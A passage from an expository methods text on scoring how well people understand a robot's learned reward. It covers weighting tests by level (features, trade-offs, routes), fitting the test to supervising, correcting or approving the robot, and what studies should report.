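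The number of tests at each level also sets that level's weight in the total. If a researcher uses three feature tests and one route test, the total mostly measures what people know about features. Sanneman and Shah's two factors make this problem more serious because they suggest that the tests don't all measure the same thing. Even with equal weights, a person who scores 1 on features and 0.4 on routes has the same total as someone who scores 0.4 and 1. The first may be able to say what is wrong with the robot but not where it will go, and the reverse may be true of the second. Anyone deciding what to teach them next needs their separate scores.

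Averaging scores makes more sense within a level than across levels. Scores for predicting the robot's route in ten rooms all measure the same ability, and their average is more reliable than a score from one room. A researcher who must use several levels to make one decision, such as whether a person may supervise the robot, can set a minimum score for each level instead of adding the scores together. A high score for knowing the weights would then not make up for being unable to predict the robot's route.

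### Matching the level to the use

People who share a space with the robot need to predict what it will do, so the researcher should test them on routes. The rooms should resemble those where the robot works, and the test should include several, because a score in one task may be a poor guide to the score in the next. Ana and Dee predict every route in the living room, kitchen and hallway described earlier, while Ben misses one and Cleo misses two. Dee's imaginary bonus and Ana's doubled scale don't affect their scores. Asking for weights instead would penalise Ana and Dee for mistakes that never cause the robot to surprise them.

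Correcting the robot requires more than knowing its routes. Sanneman and Shah argue that people teach more efficiently when they understand where the gaps in the robot's learned reward are, and a list of routes may not reveal which term is at fault. Dee would score perfectly on routes and then ask an engineer to remove a bonus that doesn't exist. Ben would be more helpful because he names the right three penalties and is only slightly wrong about one. The researcher should therefore test features and trade-offs. If the robot learns from pushes or other corrections of a fixed size, the scale of the weights matters too, and a cosine of 1 doesn't show that the scale is right. Ana, for example, would expect the robot to need more corrections than it does.

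The hardest use to test for is approval, when someone has to decide whether a robot is safe in places where nobody has seen it work. Good behaviour in a familiar room is weak evidence of this. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that however well a set of estimated weights does in one task, there are other tasks where its relative reward can be arbitrarily close to zero. *Value Alignment Verification* defines exact alignment for one environment at a time, so passing its test in a living room does not certify a robot for a hospital. Approval should therefore depend on the worst case across the places the robot might go.

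The direction of a mistake matters too, and the scores in the table don't reflect it. Cleo thinks the robot loses 6 points per metre near a person, when it actually loses 3. In the hallway she expects it to take the long clear route, but it takes the short one and passes close to someone. Ben makes the opposite mistake and expects the robot to go near people when it will keep away. Both have a regret of 1 point, Ben in the living room and Cleo in the hallway. But if the concern is that the robot will come too close to patients, only Cleo would wrongly approve it.

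For a reward with a few known penalties, the ratios between reported and true penalties give an upper limit on the error in every room. A neural network has no such ratios, and people can't report its output for every possible situation. The researcher could instead look for rooms where a person's prediction and the robot's behaviour differ most, and test people there. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest choosing test tasks in this adversarial way for robots that learn, because it could give an upper limit on the error in any task, which randomly chosen tasks don't. The search covers only the rooms that the researcher's simulator can produce.

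Readers often need a study's results for several of these uses, so the study should publish respondents' answers along with their scores. Anyone can compute every column of the table for the four respondents from their reported weights. For example, Muslimani and colleagues point out that the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can compare any two reward functions that use the same discount factor, so a researcher can apply it to a person's reported reward and the robot's without asking the person to rank anything. The weights can't be recovered from a drawn route, because many different weights fit the same route. But the route computed from a person's weights may differ from the one they would predict, so the researcher should also ask for some predictions.

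Alongside the answers, readers need these details to interpret a score:

- what the researcher used as the robot's reward, and at what point in its learning
- the formula, including the units of each feature and how it treats scale and ties
- the rooms, routes or pairs in the test, how the researcher chose them, and how much the features vary among them
- the score of someone who guesses and of someone who has seen the true reward
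- how many people the researcher excluded and why, since a failed check can also be a sign of misunderstanding
- whether people could still see the explanation while they answered

With these details, a reader who disagrees with the researcher's choice of level can rescore the answers at another one.
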